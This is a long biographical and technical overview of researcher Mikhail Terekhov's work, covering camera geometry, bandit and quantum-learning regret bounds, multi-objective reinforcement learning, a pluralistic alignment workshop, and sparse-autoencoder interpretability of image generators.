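# Mikhail Terekhov: education, doctoral research at EPFL and work in AI safety

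## Education and early research

Mikhail Terekhov is a machine-learning researcher whose papers cover computer vision, reinforcement learning, AI safety and the interpretability of image models (what their internal computations represent and do). They did a doctorate at the École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland, in Caglar Gulcehre's AI research laboratory, CLAIRE. EPFL's directory page for Gulcehre lists Terekhov as a past doctoral student, with the year 2026. MATS, a research programme that pairs early-career AI safety researchers with mentors, names Terekhov as a fellow for their work with Liu and colleagues on the cost of overseeing AI systems.

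Before EPFL, Terekhov studied at ETH Zurich, where they wrote a master's thesis in the computer science department. They held an Excellence Scholarship (ESOP) from the ETH Zurich Foundation and wrote in the thesis that they would not have been at ETH without it. Neither the thesis nor the papers from those years include the dates of the degree or the name of a first university. The thesis went online only in January 2025, but it predates the doctorate.

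### Two cameras and one scene

Terekhov's first paper, *Tangent Sampson Error* (Terekhov and Larsson, 2023), is about a small geometric calculation that computer-vision programs repeat an enormous number of times. He and Viktor Larsson of Lund University presented it at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) in October 2023.

To reconstruct a scene from photographs, a program must first work out how two cameras were positioned and oriented relative to each other. It starts from matches, which are pairs of image points that seem to show the same physical spot. A 3×3 matrix E, the essential matrix, encodes the rotation and translation between the cameras. If d₁ and d₂ are the directions in which the two cameras see the spot, a perfect match satisfies d₂ᵀEd₁ = 0, the epipolar constraint. For a given point in one image, the matching point must therefore lie on a particular line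 in the other image, or on a curve if the lens bends straight lines. Real detections are always slightly off, and the natural measure of this is the reprojection error, the smallest shift of the two points, in pixels, that would make the match exact.

Computing the error exactly is slow. Even for an ideal pinhole camera, it requires solving a sixth-degree polynomial or running an iterative method. RANSAC, a standard procedure for estimating camera positions when some matches are wrong, tries many candidate positions and may have to compute the error millions of times for one pair of images. Most programs therefore use an approximation called the Sampson error, which goes back to Paul Sampson's 1982 work on curve fitting. It divides the amount by which a match violates the constraint by the rate at which the violation changes as the points move. If the violation is 0.02, and moving the points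 by one pixel changes it by 0.01, the match is about two pixels off.

The classical formula computes that rate for a pinhole camera, a model that does not fit fisheye lenses or 360-degree panoramas. A program can flatten the picture first, but this stretches the edges and biases the error along the radius, and pictures from the widest lenses cannot be flattened into a single image.

Terekhov and Larsson kept Sampson's ratio and changed what goes into it. They replaced image points by unit viewing directions, which make sense for any camera whose rays meet in one point. The formula then needs to know how a viewing direction changes when its image point moves by a pixel. Most camera models describe only the opposite map, from directions to pixels, and many have no closed-form inverse. Here the paper's one real piece of mathematics comes in: at a unit direction, the derivative of the inverse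 map is simply the pseudoinverse J† of the derivative J of the forward map. The new error is

E_TS² = (d₂ᵀEd₁)² / (‖d₂ᵀEJ₁†‖² + ‖d₁ᵀEᵀJ₂†‖²).

Neither J₁ nor J₂ depends on E, so a program can compute them once per point and reuse them for every candidate camera position. In the paper's timings, computing the new error took 2.8 nanoseconds, compared with 1.9 for the pinhole version and 1,160 for the full reprojection error of a non-pinhole camera.

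Tests of the approximation used checkerboard photographs from many lenses, with one pixel of noise added, and compared how different error measures ranked the matches. For lenses wider than 150 degrees, the rank correlation with the true reprojection error was 1.00 to two decimals for the new measure and 0.52 for the pinhole Sampson error. Below 90 degrees, the choice of measure hardly mattered because nearly all of them agreed.

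The gains in the final camera positions are smaller. On fisheye images from one of two test collections, RANSAC found the position to within five degrees for 82.2% of pairs with the new error, compared with 74.5% with the pinhole Sampson error and 81.5% with the cosine error, a simple measure of angles. For refining a nearly correct position with the widest lenses, the full reprojection error still gave slightly lower average errors than the approximation. The method's main advantages are that it comes close to the full calculation with about a four-hundredth of the computation, and that it measures error in pixels, which are easier to relate to the noise in the detections than angles are.

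Later work supports the underlying idea. *Revisiting Sampson Approximations for Geometric Estimation Problems* (2024), which Larsson co-wrote, compared the classical Sampson error with the true error and found a very small difference, with a score of 0.991 out of 1 even at a tolerance of a tenth of a pixel. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on generating 360-degree stereo video, applies the formula outside camera positioning, to panoramas, where the derivative of the projection has a closed form.

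### Bandits, regret and the master's thesis

The thesis belongs to a different field, and in its acknowledgements Terekhov describes themselves as new to theory. It studies contextual bandits, a simple form of reinforcement learning, which means training a system by rewarding the results of its actions. The rule the system uses to choose its actions is called its policy. In a contextual bandit, the learner repeatedly chooses among options, sees some information before each choice, and afterwards learns only the reward of the option it chose. For example, a doctor reads a patient's record, picks one of several drugs and never finds out how the others would have worked.

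Theorists score such a learner by its regret, which is the total reward it loses by not always making the best choice. Suppose two options give average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. A learner that picks the worse one 20 times in 100 rounds loses 0.1 each time, so its regret is 2. Some of that loss is almost unavoidable, because the learner has to try both options to find out which is better. The important question is how regret grows with the number of rounds, T. If it grows in proportion to T, the average loss per round stays the same, but if it grows more slowly, like √T, that average shrinks towards zero.

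Parnian Kassraie and Andreas Krause advised Terekhov's thesis, *Contextual Bandit Optimization with Pre-Trained Neural Networks* (2025). It studies learners that predict rewards with a neural network pre-trained on another task. Engineers routinely pre-train networks, but the theory of neural bandits mostly covered networks trained from scratch, and its proofs required extremely wide networks. For one such method, NN-UCB, the upper bound on regret after T rounds grows like T^((2d−1)/2d), where d is the number of input dimensions. With ten dimensions the bound grows like T^0.95, which is only slightly better than the linear growth expected without learning.

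Terekhov split the network into a large representation network, which turns the input into a list of features, and a last layer, which predicts the reward as a weighted sum of those features. Pre-training provides initial weights for the representation network but not for the last layer. The proposed algorithm, Explore Twice then Commit, first makes random choices and uses the results to fit the last layer by ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a weighted sum. It then makes a second round of random choices and trains all the weights together by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts them slightly after each example to reduce the error. After that, it always chooses the option with the highest reward predicted by the trained network.

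The order matters because gradient descent can end up almost anywhere on the bumpy error surface of a neural network. Terekhov assumed only that the surface is bowl-shaped near the correct weights. Good pre-training and a fitted last layer put the starting weights inside this bowl, and in the thesis Terekhov worked out how close to the correct weights they must be for the descent to stay there with high probability.

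The regret guarantee then follows from balancing two sources of regret. Let K be the number of options and T₂ the length of the second stretch. Exploration adds regret in proportion to T₂. Descent inside the bowl reduces the squared prediction error like 1/√T₂, so the error falls like T₂^(−1/4) and the remaining rounds add about K·T·T₂^(−1/4). Longer exploration increases the first source and decreases the second. They balance at T₂ = (KT)^(4/5), and the total regret grows at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors.

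This bound holds when the number of features and the number of options are small compared with T, the inputs arrive at random, and some setting of the network predicts the average rewards exactly. It is also weaker than the √T bound theorists usually aim for. Terekhov separated exploration from exploitation because this made the analysis easier, and acknowledged that algorithms that mix the two are known to do better. For a learner that trains only the last layer, the thesis proves a second bound without the bowl assumption. This bound includes a term proportional to T and scaled by how badly the pre-trained features fit the new task, so a learner with poorly fitting features keeps losing reward for as long as it runs.

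The experiments support pre-training more strongly than the algorithm, Explore Twice then Commit. In the first, Terekhov pre-trained a network on images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, then gave it the digits 5 to 9 as a bandit problem, with a reward of 1 for each correct label. Features learned for one task can be too narrow for the next. Without a correction, four directions in feature space carried 90% of the variation, so Terekhov added a penalty that spread that 90% over 18 directions. Even so, Explore Twice then Commit had higher regret than plain greedy learners, which updated the whole network after every guess and did not deliberately explore. Terekhov did not find this surprising, since varied random inputs already provide much of the exploration. Of the two best greedy learners, the one with pre-trained weights consistently performed better.

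A second test used expert ratings of Portuguese wine, with a network pre-trained on wines of one colour and fine-tuned on the other. All the variants ended with about the same error, but pre-training reduced the number of samples needed to reach it.

### Measuring a quantum state without spoiling it

In the thesis, the learner gives up reward to gain information, because each random choice is a round in which it could have done better. *Learning pure quantum states (almost) without regret* (Lumbreras, Terekhov and Tomamichel, 2024), first posted in June, describes the same trade-off in physics, where gaining information damages the thing measured. The learner in that paper receives identical copies of an unknown quantum state, one at a time. Josep Lumbreras and Marco Tomamichel work at the National University of Singapore, and the June 2025 version of the paper lists Terekhov's address as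 EPFL.

The state is that of a qubit, the smallest quantum system. If it is pure, meaning free of classical randomness, it corresponds to a point on the surface of a sphere. To measure a copy, the learner picks a direction, also a point on the sphere, and gets a yes or a no. After a yes, the copy is in the chosen direction, and after a no, it is at the opposite point. When the chosen direction matches the state, the answer is always yes and the copy is undamaged. The further the chosen direction is from the state, the more likely the measurement is to damage the copy.

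Physicists have long known how to estimate a quantum state from many copies, a task called tomography, but they usually ignore what happens to the copies. In some applications, disturbing the copies matters. In quantum key distribution, where two parties use quantum signals to agree on a secret key, measurements can keep the equipment aligned during a run, but each disturbance introduces errors into the key. Lumbreras and colleagues therefore defined regret as the sum, over all T copies, of the probability that the chosen measurement gives the answer "no". They showed that this sum equals the total disturbance up to a constant factor. The policy is the rule for choosing the next measurement direction based on all earlier directions and answers.

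Standard tomography does badly by this score because it measures in fixed or random directions. Its regret grows in proportion to T, although the error of its final estimate is only about 1/T. An obvious fix is to explore first and then commit, as in the thesis, which reduces the growth in regret to √T. With a million copies, and ignoring constants, the learner could use 1,000 for tomography and reach an error of about 1/1,000. Measuring the other 999,000 along the estimated direction would then add about 999 to the regret, for a total near 2,000. But the final error would stay at 1/1,000, when a million copies could have reduced it to a millionth.

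Lumbreras and colleagues proved that a learner can keep its expected regret to the order of log² T while also having, at every step t, an estimate with an error of about 1/t, up to logarithmic factors. For a million copies, this bound on the regret is about 190, again ignoring constants.

This is possible because the noise disappears near the target. A measurement almost aligned with a pure state nearly always gives a yes, whereas in an ordinary bandit the best option's reward fluctuates as much as any other's, so the learner needs many repetitions to tell two good options apart. The policy exploits the low noise by giving more weight to answers with lower estimated variance. It keeps a region on the sphere that very probably contains the true state, finds the direction in which that region is longest, and measures at two points along that direction, slightly to either side of its current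 best guess. These measurements are close enough to the state to do little harm and far enough from the guess to shrink the region where it is widest. Exploring and exploiting become almost the same act, so the learner never needs a separate, wasteful phase of random trials.

The large weights also mean that one unlucky answer can throw off the whole estimate. To deal with this, the method repeats each measurement several times, computes a separate estimate from each set of answers and combines the estimates with a version of the median, which a few bad values cannot shift far.

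They also proved that, averaged over all pure states, no policy can keep regret below the order of log T. Their policy's regret is within a factor of log T of this lower bound. The result depends on the state being pure, because the noise never vanishes for a mixed state, one that includes classical randomness. Earlier work had shown that regret must then grow like √T.

The 2024 proof relied on the sphere, which describes only qubits. In larger systems the pure states form a more complicated curved surface, and the 2024 paper left that case open. Lumbreras and Tomamichel settled it without Terekhov in *Learning Pure Quantum States in Any Dimension (Almost) Without Regret* (2026), by working on one small patch of the surface at a time. Their method's regret grows like d³ log² T for a system of dimension d, so such slow growth in T is not limited to qubits.

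## Doctoral work on conflicting objectives at EPFL

After early work on learners that each had a single score to improve, Terekhov moved on at EPFL to problems with several scores, where improving one can worsen another.

No public page says when Terekhov joined CLAIRE, the Caglar Gulcehre Laboratory of Artificial Intelligence Research. The earliest dated paper that gives the laboratory as their affiliation is from July 2024, and an undated EPFL page for the CLAIRE team lists them as a doctoral assistant. On a personal page from 2024, Gulcehre describes the laboratory's aim as efficient, reliable algorithms capable of "system-2" reasoning, which is slow and deliberate. Gulcehre took a doctorate under the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, defended it in 2018, and worked at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, new network architectures and AI safety. Gulcehre joined EPFL as a tenure-track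 assistant professor, and EPFL expected the appointment to close a gap in its machine-learning research.

### Several rewards instead of one

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, each action receives a list of rewards, one for each thing the designer cares about, instead of the single number used in ordinary reinforcement learning. A mining cart might get a positive reward for ore and a negative one for the fuel it burns. The program adds up each reward separately, so a policy ends with a list of totals, and these lists have no natural ranking. Whether 10 of the first reward and none of the second is better than the reverse depends on how much the user values each reward.

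The usual remedy is a weighted sum. The user picks weights α₁, …, α_K that are zero or more and add up to 1, and the score of a policy with totals r₁, …, r_K is

α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α_K r_K.

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, totals of (10, 0) score 7 and totals of (0, 10) score 3. Fixing the weights turns the problem back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

Some policies can be compared without weighting the objectives. If one policy earns (5, 5) and another (4, 4), the first is better on both objectives. Discarding every outcome that is worse than another in this way leaves the Pareto front, the set of outcomes that cannot be improved on one objective without loss on another.

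Suppose only three policies are available, with rewards of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). All three lie on the Pareto front, since switching from any one to another increases one reward and reduces the other. If the first reward has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the policies score 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so one of the two extreme policies always scores 5 or more, and the compromise never scores best. Had it earned (6, 6), it would have scored best for every w between 0.4 and 0.6. A weighted sum can't select a point that lies below a line between two other available points, and (4, 4) lies below the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), which passes through (5, 5).

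Tossing a coin to choose between the two extreme policies earns (5, 5) on average, which is better than (4, 4) for a user who cares about averages over many runs. But each run then ends with 10 of one reward and none of the other, so a user who needs some of both every time has reason to prefer (4, 4).

### One network for every trade-off

*In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Terekhov and Gulcehre, 2024) uses a single network that takes the weights as an input, along with the state of the environment. The user sets the weights after training, and the same network can then drive the cart thriftily or greedily. A designer who does not know the right weights in advance could also train a separate policy for each of many weightings, but each added policy requires more computation.

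Terekhov and Gulcehre complained that multi-objective reinforcement learning had stayed with toy problems while researchers were already using single-reward methods to train language models and control robots. They suspected this was because many multi-objective methods stored every policy explicitly, and many others relied on Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action and can become unstable with deep networks. They turned to methods that adjust the policy directly.

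Training repeats one cycle. The program draws a random set of weights and runs the current policy with them. A part of the network known as the critic predicts how much of each reward the policy will earn from each state onwards, and the program compares these predictions with what the policy went on to earn. The weights then combine the differences into one number, the advantage of an action:

A = Σᵢ αᵢ (Qᵢ − Vᵢ) / σᵢ.

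Here Qᵢ is the amount of reward i that followed the action, Vᵢ is the critic's prediction, and σᵢ is the typical spread of that reward. Dividing by σᵢ keeps a reward counted in hundreds from outweighing one counted in single digits. If A is positive, the program makes the action more likely under those weights, and if it is negative, less likely. Suppose an action brought in 3 more ore than predicted and used 2 more fuel, with both spreads equal to 1. Under equal weights the advantage is +0.5, so the action becomes more likely. With weights of 0.2 on ore and 0.8 on fuel, the advantage is −1, so it becomes less likely. The network can learn both responses because the weights are part of its input.

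Terekhov and Gulcehre built two algorithms on this cycle. MOPPO extends Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method. PPO trains on each batch of experience several times (four in this work) and removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than 20% from its starting value. MOA2C extends Advantage Actor-Critic, a simpler method without this limit, and they used it mainly for comparison.

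Competing rewards push the same connections in a network in opposite directions, and the pushes can cancel out. It was not obvious where the weights should enter the network, so Terekhov and Gulcehre compared three designs. In the multi-body network, each reward has its own first layer, and the weights set how much each layer contributes to the rest of the network. The merge network processes the state and the weights separately and multiplies the two results, number by number. The hypernetwork is a second network that takes the weights as input and produces the last layer of the main network. They also tried each design with and without a "trunk" of layers shared by the policy and the critic.

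A further problem was keeping the policy random enough to explore. The standard approach pays the learner a fixed bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are, and the results depend heavily on the size of that bonus. Terekhov and Gulcehre set a target for the entropy instead, starting at the maximum and falling as training went on, and let the bonus adjust itself:

λ_new = λ_old + η̃ (H_target − H),

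where H is the current entropy, λ the bonus and η̃ a small step size. If the policy becomes predictable too early, the bonus rises. If it stays random for too long, the bonus falls and can turn into a penalty.

### Treasure, ore and a robot arm

The first test was *Deep Sea Treasure*, in which a submarine moves on a grid, using one unit of fuel per step, and larger treasures lie further away. All the methods solved it within about 100,000 steps, apart from a few outliers where one reward had almost no weight. This version of the test has a convex Pareto front, so it could not reveal the weakness of weighted sums.

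In *Minecart*, which is harder, a cart moves over a plane and collects two kinds of ore, with one reward for each ore and a third for the fuel it burns. The yield of each mine is random in one version and fixed in the other. In *Reacher*, a robot arm with two joints earns four rewards, each based on how close its tip is to one of four targets.

Both rival methods also use a single network. Envelope Q-learning takes the weights as input, as MOPPO does, but learns the values of actions. Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN) take the user's desired outcome as input, so a user can ask for (4, 4) whether or not it lies in a dent. But PCN learns from stored runs and does not suit random environments, where a good run may have been luck, so Terekhov and Gulcehre left it out of their experiments on the random *Minecart*.

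They used two measures. Expected utility is the average weighted score over randomly drawn weights. Hypervolume is the size of the region dominated by the outcomes found, measured from a fixed reference point. The two can disagree sharply, as they do for the three policies above. Measured from (0, 0), the hypervolume is 16, all of it due to the compromise, because each extreme policy scores zero on one objective. If the user always picks the best policy for the weights drawn, expected utility is 7.5 with or without the compromise.

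The table gives averages over five training runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. The MOPPO rows use a shared trunk and the same entropy schedule.

| Method | *Minecart*, random: hypervolume | Expected utility | *Minecart*, fixed: hypervolume | Expected utility | *Reacher*: hypervolume (tens of millions) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPPO, multi-body | 132.7 ± 11.3 | 0.27 ± 0.02 | 136.2 ± 10.1 | 0.27 ± 0.02 | 2.64 ± 0.87 | 19.09 ± 3.48 |
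| MOPPO, hypernetwork | 97.9 ± 16.5 | 0.18 ± 0.03 | 93.8 ± 6.0 | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 2.45 ± 0.91 | 17.34 ± 4.99 |
| MOPPO, merge | 84.2 ± 14.1 | 0.03 ± 0.05 | 50.4 ± 42.1 | −0.22 ± 0.26 | 3.33 ± 0.17 | 21.73 ± 0.72 |
| PCN | – | – | 106.7 ± 10.0 | 0.30 ± 0.06 | 1.91 ± 0.23 | 15.41 ± 1.72 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 104.7 ± 9.5 | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 77.4 ± 4.7 | 0.38 ± 0.07 | 2.73 ± 0.60 | 19.78 ± 2.65 |

On *Minecart*, the multi-body network has the largest hypervolume, but Envelope Q-learning has higher expected utility, so a user who sets the weights and takes the result would on average do better with the older method. Terekhov and Gulcehre called this comparison ambiguous. They attribute part of their lead in hypervolume to the randomness of their policies, which lets the policies cover the Pareto front more densely than the other methods' deterministic ones.

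Terekhov and Gulcehre claimed a clearer win on the robot arm. Their results support this against PCN. The best MOPPO design was also ahead of Envelope Q-learning on both measures, but the spreads overlap and there were only five runs. Envelope Q-learning sometimes collapsed late in training, so they reported its results from its best point and their own methods' results from the end of training, which favored Envelope Q-learning.

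No design was best on every task. The merge network was the worst of the three on *Minecart* and the best on *Reacher*. Sharing the trunk helped the multi-body network on *Minecart* but seems to have hurt it on *Reacher*, where the version without sharing reached a hypervolume of 3.21. Anyone adopting the method would have to try several designs on their own problem.

The choice of algorithm made a larger difference. With a merge network and a shared trunk on the random *Minecart*, MOPPO reached a hypervolume of 76.7 and MOA2C only 28.3, probably because MOPPO reuses its data. The self-adjusting bonus was convenient but did not improve results. Its three schedules gave hypervolumes between 74 and 81, while a fixed bonus of 0.01 gave 84. But a fixed bonus of 0.001 made training collapse in all twelve settings tried, and 0.1 gave only 41, so the automatic version avoids a risky search for the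 right value. With MOA2C, it made training diverge. Dividing by the spread σᵢ lowered the hypervolume on this task from 92.4 to 76.7, but Terekhov and Gulcehre kept it because it prevents the units of the rewards from affecting the method.

The paper contains no theory of when such training should succeed, and its experiments cover only problems with a short list of possible actions. Its most basic limit, shown in the worked example, is that maximising weighted sums gives a learner no incentive to find outcomes in a dent of the front. Terekhov and Gulcehre acknowledged this and proposed scores that are not weighted sums as the next step. For instance, a score equal to the smaller of the two totals would rank (4, 4) first, because its score would be 4 and the other two outcomes would each score 0.

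Terekhov was one of six authors on a project with the insurer AXA that dealt with the conflict between return and risk. In *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards*, Karzanov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train agents that move money between stocks, government bonds and a standard mix of 60% stocks and 40% bonds. The reward compares each allocation with the one that would have been best in hindsight. In test periods before, during and after the pandemic, the agents returned on average 6.4%, 12.8% and −0.7% a year, against 5.6%, 10.5% and −2.6% for the fixed mix. The higher return came with more risk in the pandemic period, when the agents' largest fall from a peak was 26.6%, against 21.6% for the fixed mix.

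### Pluralistic alignment and the 2024 workshop

Alignment means making an AI system behave in line with human values and intentions, but this definition doesn't specify whose. Developers commonly train language models on people's preferences between answers. In their survey *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs*, Shetty, Naseem and colleagues (2026) argue that this training captures average opinion and risks treating disagreement as noise. Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems serve people whose values differ.

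The three usual forms of pluralistic alignment come from *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024). The survey illustrates them with the question of whether a country should drastically reduce immigration. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers, including the cases for and against a reduction. (The Overton window is the range of views a society treats as acceptable.) A steerable model answers from whatever perspective the user specifies, so it produces arguments against the reduction from a far-left position and for it from a far-right one. A distributional model reproduces the spread of opinion in a population. If 80% of people oppose the reduction, its answer is "no" 80% of the time and "yes" 20% of the time.

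Shetty and colleagues recommend the Overton form for advice and the distributional form for simulating how a population would respond. A person asking for advice would gain little from a distributional model because they would see only one answer, not the spread. The Overton form requires somebody to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a badly drawn window creates false balance by including fringe views. The Overton form also fails when the answer has to be a single word.

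The survey cites "Terekhov et al. 2024" as an example of the workshops that major conferences now devote to the subject. This was the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop, held on 14 December 2024 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which took place in Vancouver according to AIhub's *What's coming up at #NeurIPS2024?* (2024). The conference page, NeurIPS's *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop*, lists nine organisers without giving any of them a separate title: Terekhov, Moksh Jain, Ruyuan Wan, Maarten Sap, Mitchell Gordon, Dongyeop Kang, Gulcehre, Amy Zhang and He He. The survey's citation uses Terekhov's name because he is listed first. The programme had about forty contributed works, and the keynote speakers included Melanie Mitchell and the philosopher Seth Lazar. Lazar spoke on the philosophical foundations of pluralistic alignment, according to MINT Lab's *NeurIPS Keynote*.

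The workshop's second edition was held in Seoul in July 2026 at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. Wan, Sap, Kang and Zhang were again among the organisers, but Terekhov and Gulcehre were not. According to the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop site, this edition aims to build diverse and often conflicting values into AI systems, drawing on political philosophy, social science and the study of how people use computers. Its topics range from handling disagreement among the people who label training data to democratic procedures for choosing an AI system's values.

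Those aims also include "multi-objective alignment", the closest the organisers come to the subject of Terekhov's 2024 paper. Terekhov's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, offers a looser link. It lists multi-objective reinforcement learning as an interest alongside RLHF, the training of language models on human preferences.

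## Interpretability, AI safety and the end of the doctorate

In October 2024, three months after the paper on multi-objective reinforcement learning, Terekhov and seven colleagues posted *Unpacking SDXL Turbo: Interpreting Text-to-Image Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of the inner workings of an image generator. They later renamed it *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024).

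Viacheslav Surkov of EPFL and Chris Wendler of Northeastern University are equal first authors. Terekhov is fourth of the eight authors, and the author list does not specify Terekhov's contribution. Antonio Mari, Justin Deschenaux, Robert West and Gulcehre were also at EPFL, and David Bau was at Northeastern. West heads the university's Data Science & AI Lab and, according to EPFL's *Robert West* page, works on AI, language processing and computational social science. West's laboratory and CLAIRE share at least one doctoral student, Tim Davidson, whose feedback is acknowledged in the paper.

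### How the method works

SDXL Turbo turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in one to four steps. Its developers made it from SDXL, a slower model that usually takes 20 steps or more. Its network shrinks a grid of numbers, processes it at a small size and enlarges it again. During this process, eleven groups of layers, called transformer blocks, bring in the text of the prompt, and each adds an update to the grid it receives. In the blocks that Surkov and colleagues studied, the grid has 16 × 16 positions with 1,280 numbers at each.

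A single one of those numbers often has no clear meaning, because it can be high for several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents each concept as a direction in the 1,280-dimensional space instead of a single coordinate. The space has room for far more than 1,280 directions that are nearly at right angles, so the network can represent many more concepts than it has coordinates. The directions still overlap a little, so this works only when few concepts are active at once.

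A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for these directions. Its first layer, the encoder, takes the activity h at one position, computes a score for each feature in a large learned set, and sets all but the k highest scores to zero. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activity from the features that remain:

h ≈ b + s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + s_n f_n.

Each f is a feature (a direction of length 1), each s is its score, and b is a constant offset. Training adjusts both layers to reduce the squared difference between h and the rebuilt version, without anyone specifying which concepts the features should represent.

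Suppose the activity has only two numbers and the features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two can rebuild the activity (3, 4) with scores of 3 and 4, but the third can do it alone with a score of 5. If k is 1, only the third can rebuild the activity exactly. A direction that appears often in the data therefore tends to get its own feature.

A feature that never reaches the top k gets no correction from this training and can stay useless. Surkov and colleagues added a smaller error term that trains unused features to rebuild the activity too, and they found no unused features at the end.

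To choose where to apply the method, they left out one block's update at a time and looked at the pictures, and four of the eleven blocks had the largest effect. They then ran SDXL Turbo in its one-step mode on 1.5 million image captions and stored the updates from those four blocks. Each grid has 256 positions, which gave 384 million training examples per block. Each block got its own autoencoder with 5,120 features, four times the number of values at a position. They used the updates rather than the whole grid to learn what each block contributes.

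### Switching features on and off

The experimenter switches a feature on by adding a multiple of its direction to the block's update while the picture is forming, and switches it off by subtracting one. The amount can differ from position to position, so Surkov and colleagues built SAEPaint, an app that lets a user change a feature in only part of the picture by brushing over it. One of their examples applies a "tiger texture" feature to a pirate's face.

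They also strengthened or weakened features in proportion to their existing activity. In a picture of a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue, weakening one feature removed the strings of lights in the background, and weakening another removed the umbrellas and tents. In a third test, they used an empty prompt and switched off every feature in a block except one, to see what that feature would produce by itself.

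From these trials they assigned rough roles to the blocks. The first, which they call the composition block, affects the layout of the scene and the objects in it. The detail block adds local features such as collars and buttons, and the style block changes colour, texture and lighting. Users of the model already called the composition and style blocks by those names. The role of the middle block remained unclear. Some of its features respond to locations, such as the left side of a face, but changing them has little visible effect.

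The table below compares the blocks. Similarity is how alike pictures are, on average, when the same feature is strongly active in them, as scored by CLIP, a model that compares images and text by content. Colour spread is the average distance of active pixels from the feature's average colour. The last column shows how much pixel values change when a feature is greatly weakened, inside and outside the region where it was active. The largest possible distance between two colours is 765.

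| Block | Similarity, features | Similarity, neurons | Colour spread | Change inside / outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 0.76 | 0.65 | 86.2 | 148.2 / 116.0 |
| Middle | 0.70 | 0.67 | 84.7 | 69.2 / 32.2 |
| Detail | 0.74 | 0.67 | 86.3 | 105.3 / 38.4 |
| Style | 0.73 | 0.66 | 73.8 | 125.0 / 26.8 |

Random pairs of pictures score 0.57 for similarity, and pictures from the same prompt score 0.89. The features are therefore more specific than single neurons, much more so in the composition block and slightly more so in the middle block. The last column supports the division of labour. Weakening a style feature changes its own region almost five times as much as the rest of the picture, while weakening a composition feature changes nearly everything. The paper swaps the labels for changes inside and outside the region, but according to its text the changes are larger inside, and only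 that reading fits the numbers.

For the composition block, Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a caption for each feature from sample pictures. The captions include "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs" and "Yarn and Knitting Textiles". They then found the 100 image captions closest to each feature's caption and generated pictures from them. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% for random prompts. The other 40% could be due to a poor caption, a picture that did not follow its prompt, or a feature that does not respond to every example of its subject, and the test cannot separate these causes.

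### A benchmark for editing

A more demanding test moved features from one picture to another. Surkov and colleagues took pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny" in place of "pig". They generated both pictures from the same starting noise and used an image-segmentation program to locate the animals. For each feature, they calculated its share of all feature activity inside the pig and subtracted its share inside the bunny. A feature with 8% of the activity in the pig and 1% in the bunny would score 0.07. They then generated the bunny again, adding the features with the highest scores and subtracting those with the lowest.

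A good edit brings the picture closer to the pig prompt without changing much else. The benchmark, RIEBench, measures both, using 296 pairs in nine categories of edit. Surkov and colleagues kept only the pairs for which the generator had drawn what the prompts described and the segmentation program had detected it, so the results apply to cases where the model already works well.

In eight of the nine categories, edits made with features matched the new prompt better for a given amount of change than edits made with individual neurons or with "steering", which moves all the activity in the region at once. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often just moved to another part of the picture. Steering was still competitive, and moving more features across at normal strength brought the result closer to that of steering, apart from the autoencoder's error in rebuilding the activity.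 The advantage of features is finer control, since an editor can move some of a pig's traits and leave the others.

In the benchmark, the style block supplied most of the chosen features for changes of colour, material, background and style, and the detail block supplied most of them for the other categories. The composition block contributed few, which surprised Surkov and colleagues because it had strong effects in the app. This may be because the two prompts in each test differ by one word and give pictures with nearly the same layout, so there is little composition to transfer.

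### From one step to many

The new title, *One-Step is Enough*, comes from the further finding that the autoencoders, trained only on one-step pictures, also rebuilt the activity well in SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and in the slower SDXL. Features from one model could therefore change pictures in the other. This is useful because storing activity from every step would require much more data.

SDXL needed one adjustment because it normally runs the network twice at each step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the results. A feature added to both runs therefore largely cancels out. The tiger texture did not appear when added to both runs, even at double strength, but it did when the experimenters added it only to the run with the prompt. Adding it to that run and subtracting it from the other worked best.

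They also trained an autoencoder on one layer of FLUX Schnell, an image generator with a different design, and could alter its pictures too. They give examples for FLUX but no benchmark, so the evidence is strongest for the SDXL family. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025), which cites the study, applies the same family of methods to large image generators.

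### Later doubts about sparse autoencoders

Several later tests of sparse autoencoders came from a MATS cohort that included Terekhov. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which MATS lists among that cohort's research, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used the autoencoders to detect concepts in the activity of language models. They chose hard conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels, where good features ought to help most. Adding sparse autoencoders to a collection of simpler methods did not consistently improve the results.

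In *Sparse but Wrong*, also on the MATS list, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an autoencoder blends concepts that tend to occur together if k, the number of features allowed to be active, is too low. It does so because a blend rebuilds the activity better than either concept alone. If k is too high, the autoencoder blends them in other ways. They concluded that k is too low in most autoencoders commonly used on language models.

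This matters for the image study because Surkov and colleagues could not use reconstruction quality to find the right value of k. The share of variation that the autoencoders could reconstruct rose with every increase in k. The researchers used k = 10 for their first working autoencoders, which produced many of the example pictures, and k = 160 for the editing benchmark.

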